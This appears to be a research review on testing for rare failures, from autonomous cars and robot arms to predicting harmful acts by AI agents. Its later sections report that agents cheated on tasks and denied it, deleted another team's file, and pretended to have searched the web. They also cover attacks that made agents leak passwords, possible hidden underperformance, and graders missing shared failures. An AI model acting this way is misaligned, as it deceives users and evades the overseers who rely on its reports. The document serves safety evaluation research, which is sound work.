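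Few testers can run a real car thousands of times. In *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate a crash rate from 5, 10 or 20 cut-ins. A random sample that small would rarely include a crash, since even the riskiest of their simulated cars crashed in only 0.3% of cut-ins.

Li and colleagues instead searched for a fixed set of scenarios with the smallest worst-case error across four stand-in driver models. A neural network learns which scenarios tend to have similar outcomes, and each test result then counts for all the ordinary traffic that resembles the tested scenario. Most of the chosen scenarios lie near the points where the stand-ins begin to crash, because outcomes are most likely to differ between cars there. The few tests roughly locate the boundary where the tested car begins to crash, and traffic data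 show how often cars cross it.

The next table shows the average error as a share of the true crash rate, with the range across three simulated cars. The last column shows the error that the method exceeded in 1% of repetitions.

| Tests | Random | Evenly spread | Chosen with stand-ins | Chosen with stand-ins, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 197–199% | 113–162% | 24–42% | 63–95% |
| 10 | 194–199% | 97–116% | 20–31% | 36–60% |
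| 20 | 188–197% | 59–76% | 13–23% | 31–52% |

An error of 30% is small for ten tests of such a rare event. But the three cars used the same driver formula as the stand-ins, with different settings, so they differed only mildly from them. Li and colleagues also prove a limit on the error, which holds if the tested car's crash probabilities are a weighted average of the stand-ins'. The limit does not cover a car that crashes for a reason none of the stand-ins share, such as a sensor fault, and ten tests near the expected boundary would probably miss such a fault.

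### From simulator to test track

All these cars were simulated, and a failure in one simulator may not occur in another, let alone on a road. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that runs scenarios in several simulators. In one version, a classifier predicts where two simulators will give different results and screens candidate scenarios before the tool runs them. This version found about 38% more valid failures on average and made the search more efficient in two of three case studies. Matching results are still only indirect evidence about a real car, because the simulators may share an error.

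Work from late 2026 is still done in simulation. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses a neural network to help choose tests for drones. *SimFusion* (2026) combines simple and detailed driving simulators. One of the methods it is compared with trains a predictor on detailed runs and skips a new run when the prediction's whole margin of error falls on one side of the pass-or-fail line. This avoids more runs than ranking candidates does, but the tester accepts some predicted failures without observing them.

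Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used adversarial traffic on a physical track. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then used weighting to correct the crash rate for the extra danger. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware, an open-source driving system, had an estimated rate of one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

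The researchers next ran Autoware in a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles at the University of Michigan's test track. The Lincoln had several kinds of crash with the virtual vehicles, consistent with the simulation. The test included the real car's steering and brakes but not its perception, because the software received the virtual vehicles' exact positions. It shows that the method can run on a real car, but not how much testing the method saves, because Liu and colleagues give a crash rate only for the simulation. They also tested a Tesla in ten cases with a dummy car and a dummy child, and the Tesla passed all ten. They chose those cases by how hard the car would need to brake, without using a predictor.

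### Predicting what will break a robot

For a robot arm that works from camera images, building an accurate simulator of a new scene can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, keep the robot's real policy and use edited photographs as the substitute for new scenes. Their method has five steps:

1. Take photographs from the start of ordinary episodes and use an image-editing model to change one thing, such as the colour of the light.
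2. Have a second AI model choose the best of four edits, or reject them all.
3. Feed the edited photograph to the policy and measure how far its internal representation is from those of familiar photographs.
4. Count the photograph as abnormal if the distance is above a threshold. The threshold makes the share of abnormal photographs in ordinary scenes match the robot's usual failure rate.
5. Predict the success rate in the changed scene as one minus the share of abnormal photographs.

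The method needs only the usual success rate, not recorded failures. It relies on the assumption that a robot fails more often in scenes unfamiliar to its policy.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials of two grasping policies under twelve changes of scene, including coloured lights, new backgrounds, extra objects, a person nearby and a different table height. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The predicted ranking of the changes by how much they hurt performance was also close to the true one, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. For example, the method correctly predicted that moving the table by a few centimetres would reduce success much more than having a person stand beside it.

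The researchers say errors of this size are roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per change. That is reasonable for the first policy, since chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points, but chance can't explain most of the 19-point error. Poor editing doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because real photographs of the changed scenes gave errors of 20 and 21 points, though these figures come from far fewer images.

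Majumdar and colleagues then used the predictions to decide where to collect more training data. For one policy, they recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where it was predicted to perform worst, which took about an hour per condition. After further training, the robot succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often with other lighting and backgrounds, for which it had no new data. They did not train a comparison policy on the same amount of data from other conditions, so part of the gain may have come simply from more varied data.

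The method can't detect a danger that doesn't show in a photograph, such as a heavier object. It also predicts average success under broad conditions for policies that fail about a third of the time even in ordinary scenes. Finding the one arrangement in 100,000 that makes a reliable robot fail would require telling apart individual scenes within the same condition, which these trials did not test.

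## Can weaker language models predict the rare failures of stronger ones?

No published study seems to have trained a predictor on the harmful acts of older language models and then used it to choose tests for a newer one. Related experiments suggest that language models share many weaknesses, so results from older models should help a tester find some of a new model's failures. But at least two recent OpenAI models have failed in ways their predecessors had not.

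### Applying the method to language models

A language model produces text, and an agent built on one can also run programs, edit files and browse the web. Each part of the method has a counterpart:

| | Simulated car or robot | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | Track shape or starting pose | Instructions, task, files and tools |
| Chance | Noise in the simulator | Random choice of words, replies from outside services |
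| Training log | Outcomes of earlier checkpoints | Transcripts or test results of older models |
| Failure | Crash or fall | Harmful or deceptive act, as judged by a grader |

The grader is usually another language model, which reads the transcript and decides whether the agent did something wrong.

Scoring a task is still much cheaper than running an agent on it. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $225, or 45 cents a task, for running an agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Having a language model rate each task's difficulty beforehand cost 1.6 cents a task with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.04 cents with GPT-4o mini, a much older and weaker model.

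### Why language models are harder to test this way

Similar starting poses usually carry similar risks for a humanoid, whose pose is only a few dozen numbers, but a prompt can be any text, and one sentence can change the outcome completely. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios that began with a record of unsafe behaviour and asked them to choose the next action. Adding one sentence that told the model to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour made leading models choose an unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time. Without that sentence, Anthropic's flagship models almost never did. A predictor that gave similar risk estimates for the prompts with and without the sentence would be badly wrong about one of them. But the sentence had a large effect on models from five companies, so a predictor that learned its effect from one model could have applied it to the others.

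The tester also has to recreate the files and services the agent was using. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a language model to imitate the replies of an agent's tools. They asked another model to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first it picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. Few testers outside the company that ran the agent would have all of these.

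Grading is a bigger problem, because a grader has to interpret a transcript, whereas one measurement shows whether a humanoid has fallen. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic in one run in 100,000, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. A million runs would contain about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms, so a predictor trained on those labels would mostly learn to predict the grader's mistakes. People could check the flagged runs to remove false alarms, but this wouldn't find the failures that the grader missed. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm the cases of cheating that its software found in old transcripts, but warns that the software may have missed some. Asking agents whether they cheated is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on the UK AI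 Security Institute's cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

A grader may also have the same weaknesses as the agent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. A grader is therefore more likely to log a failure as a pass if it would have failed in the same way.

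The public record of the most serious acts by AI agents is very small. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. These cases come from many different situations, and there are fewer of them than the 194 to 270 failures Biagiola and Tonella used to train their classifiers.

### Choosing tests for a new agent

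Asgari and colleagues come closest to a direct test, although they studied ordinary failures to complete a task. They used published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks to compare ways of choosing which tasks to run. In the best method for finding failures, Claude Sonnet 5 rated each task on several kinds of difficulty, such as how hard the bug would be to locate, and the tasks with the highest totals were run first. On SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks chosen this way produced a median of 53.0 failures, compared with 27.4 for 100 random tasks.

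That is a 1.9-fold speed-up, out of a possible 3.7-fold for agents that fail 27% of the time. The difficult tasks also cost more to run, about $80 per hundred compared with $45. With the $8 spent on rating the tasks included, both methods found about 0.6 failures per dollar. The ratings can be reused for other agents, but even without their cost, the gain per dollar was only about 9%.

The overall pattern was similar when GPT-4o mini rated the tasks instead. So a weak model can help predict where much stronger ones will fail, at least on ordinary tasks. But GPT-4o mini based its ratings on reading the tasks, not on its own failures.

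Only one method in the comparison used other agents' results. It started with the tasks that about half of the other agents had solved, a rule originally meant for ranking agents, not finding failures. It found 39.8 failures on SWE-bench Verified, more than random testing. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a typical agent fails 73% of tasks, it found only 63.9 failures, compared with 88.6 for random testing, because the tasks that nearly every agent fails come late in its order. A closer equivalent of a failure predictor would start with the tasks that most older agents failed. Asgari and colleagues had the data for that method but did not include it.

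### Replaying the failures of older models

Developers often keep prompts that made earlier models misbehave and run each new model on them. Williams and colleagues compared this practice with a method they call deployment simulation. It takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply from each and has the new model write its own. In both cases, a grader then counts the misbehaviour.

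Both methods were also tested on whether they could predict if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. For kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from old failures were right 54% of the time, little better than chance, while deployment simulation was right 92% of the time. This is probably because a set of old failures measures progress only on those prompts, while the rate in ordinary use also depends on prompts that never caused trouble before.

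This is evidence against using old failures to measure a newer model's failure rate. Old failures may still help find new ones, because a prompt that made an older model fail may be much more likely than a random prompt to make a newer one fail. The comparison also covered only a few kinds of disallowed content, such as sexual material.

Simulating random conversations, like random testing, can easily miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of including. They suggest importance sampling, which draws risky conversations more often. A predictor trained on older models could choose those conversations, but Williams and colleagues have not tried this.

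### Do different models fail in the same places?

Such a predictor can work only if the prompts that are riskiest for older models are also riskier than average for the new one. Studies of multiple-choice questions give some evidence that this is true. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

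These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. A tester needs to know how much more often the new model fails where the old one failed. Goel and colleagues' measure comes closer to this. It builds on an older one, error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is 0.5 and both fail on 5.5% of questions. Testing the second model only on questions the first one failed therefore raises the share of tests that find a failure from 10% to 55%.

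Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, the overlap in mistakes grew with accuracy. But they compared each model only with others of similar accuracy, so the result doesn't show how well a weak model's mistakes predict a strong one's. The mistakes were also wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, which are very different from failures such as deceiving a user.

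Attacks on agents are closer to the catastrophic failures this report covers. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public competition in which people tried to make agents break rules, for example by posting passwords or erasing files. About 4% of chats led to a violation, and 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models. If these figures are comparable, reusing an attack may succeed several times as often as trying a new one. The figures don't show whether attacks that work on weaker models also work on stronger ones.

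Recent models produce plenty of milder failures to learn from. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, its newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%.

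The averages don't show whether all three models cheat in the same scenarios. Even if they do, a model that cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash may be a poor guide to which scenarios to test. Suppose it always cheats in 16 of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 9. A tester who ran only those 16 on a newer model would find cheating at most 1.6 times as fast as one who ran all 25. If Flash's cheating rate varies more gradually between scenarios, ranking the scenarios by that rate could help more.

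### Predicting success task by task

A predictor also needs a way to describe prompts so that results on one help predict results on another. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate about 16,000 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each question requires. A nineteenth number describes how hard the answer is to guess. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer correctly.

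The average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A large language model trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar kinds but lost more accuracy on new ones. A few well-chosen numbers may therefore describe a prompt better than its full text does when the test questions differ from the logged ones.

An AUROC of 0.75 could be useful for finding rare failures. If the scores of passes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the 1% of prompts ranked most likely to fail would contain about 8.5% of the failures. Testing those prompts would find failures eight or nine times as fast as random sampling, or about 18 times as fast with an AUROC of 0.84. The bell-curve assumption is untested for rare failures, since even the most accurate of the 15 models failed 16% of the questions.

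Each of these classifiers learned from the results of the model whose answers it predicted. The ratings don't depend on the model, so a tester could train a classifier on older models' results in the same way. To predict harmful acts, though, the tester would need different scales, perhaps for how much an agent could gain by cheating or how easily it could do damage. Zhou and colleagues say others could extend their method to traits that affect safety.

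### Forecasting from the same model's near misses

Researchers can also test the new model itself on a small scale to study failures that have not happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests on 100 to 1,000 prompts to estimate how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment would be.

Their method depends on measuring the failure probability *f*(*x*) of each prompt, even when it is tiny. A tester can estimate it by running the same prompt many times. For one specific harmful reply, the tester can also calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each word, which is impossible with a robot. The method then has three steps:

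1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *f*).
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of *n*, where a score is in the top 1/*n* of all prompts.
3. Extend the line to the size of the deployment.

A straight line means that −log *f* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In this example, the factor is 0.75:

| Riskiest share of prompts | −log *f* | Failure probability of at least | |
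|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.1% | measured |
| 0.01% | 5.2 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 0.001% | 3.9 | 2% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They predicted the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and 72% of their predictions were within a factor of ten. Their predictions were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

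These forecasts show how high the risk is likely to rise, but not which prompts will cause it. They also assume that users will write the same kinds of prompts as the tester. The researchers checked the forecasts only up to 100,000 prompts, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

The measured probabilities could still help train a failure predictor. They work like a near-miss score that nobody has to design for each task, because they distinguish a prompt with a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful reply from a prompt with a one in a million chance, even if neither has produced a harmful reply yet. An older model could supply such probabilities for any number of prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast each model's failures from its own results, so their forecasts don't show whether the riskiest prompts for one model are also the riskiest for its successor.

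### Failures with no precedent

Results from older models help least when a new model fails in a new way. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini at writing tests that reproduce software bugs. GPT-5-mini failed less often overall, but with one of the two tools it sometimes misunderstood what the test was meant to show, which GPT-4o-mini had never done. The study attributes the increase partly to tasks on which GPT-4o-mini had made mechanical errors. GPT-4o-mini probably didn't get far enough on those tasks for a misunderstanding to matter. A predictor trained on its results could still flag such tasks as risky, but it would predict the wrong type of failure.

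Harmful acts may be harder to anticipate, because a model must be capable enough to carry them out. An older model that can't find a security hole will never break into a server, so tasks where a stronger model could break in will look safe based on the older model's record.

Williams and colleagues describe a new kind of failure in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. No predictor trained on earlier models' outcomes could have learned this failure from examples. However, replaying the earlier models' conversations with GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before release, because ordinary old prompts were enough to trigger it. Old prompts can therefore help find failures that earlier models never showed.

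Researchers can know about a failure and still misjudge how common it will be. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation predicted 1.7 cases of this behaviour per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test set-up and real use. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the test replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves users, a difference they have since corrected.

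Old prompts may not be enough to find a new model's failures when it does a new kind of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for a long time. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and monitoring. Prompts from conversations with models that stopped sooner would have given the new model few chances to fail in those ways.

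Some new failures might still show up in the new model's own training log. For example, a model could gradually learn during training to do worse work on certain tasks without saying so. Older models' results wouldn't show this, but the model's own earlier checkpoints might. That would be a reason to prefer the original form of the method, which learns from the same agent's training, to one that relies on older models. But if the grader missed the behaviour, the log would record those failures as passes.
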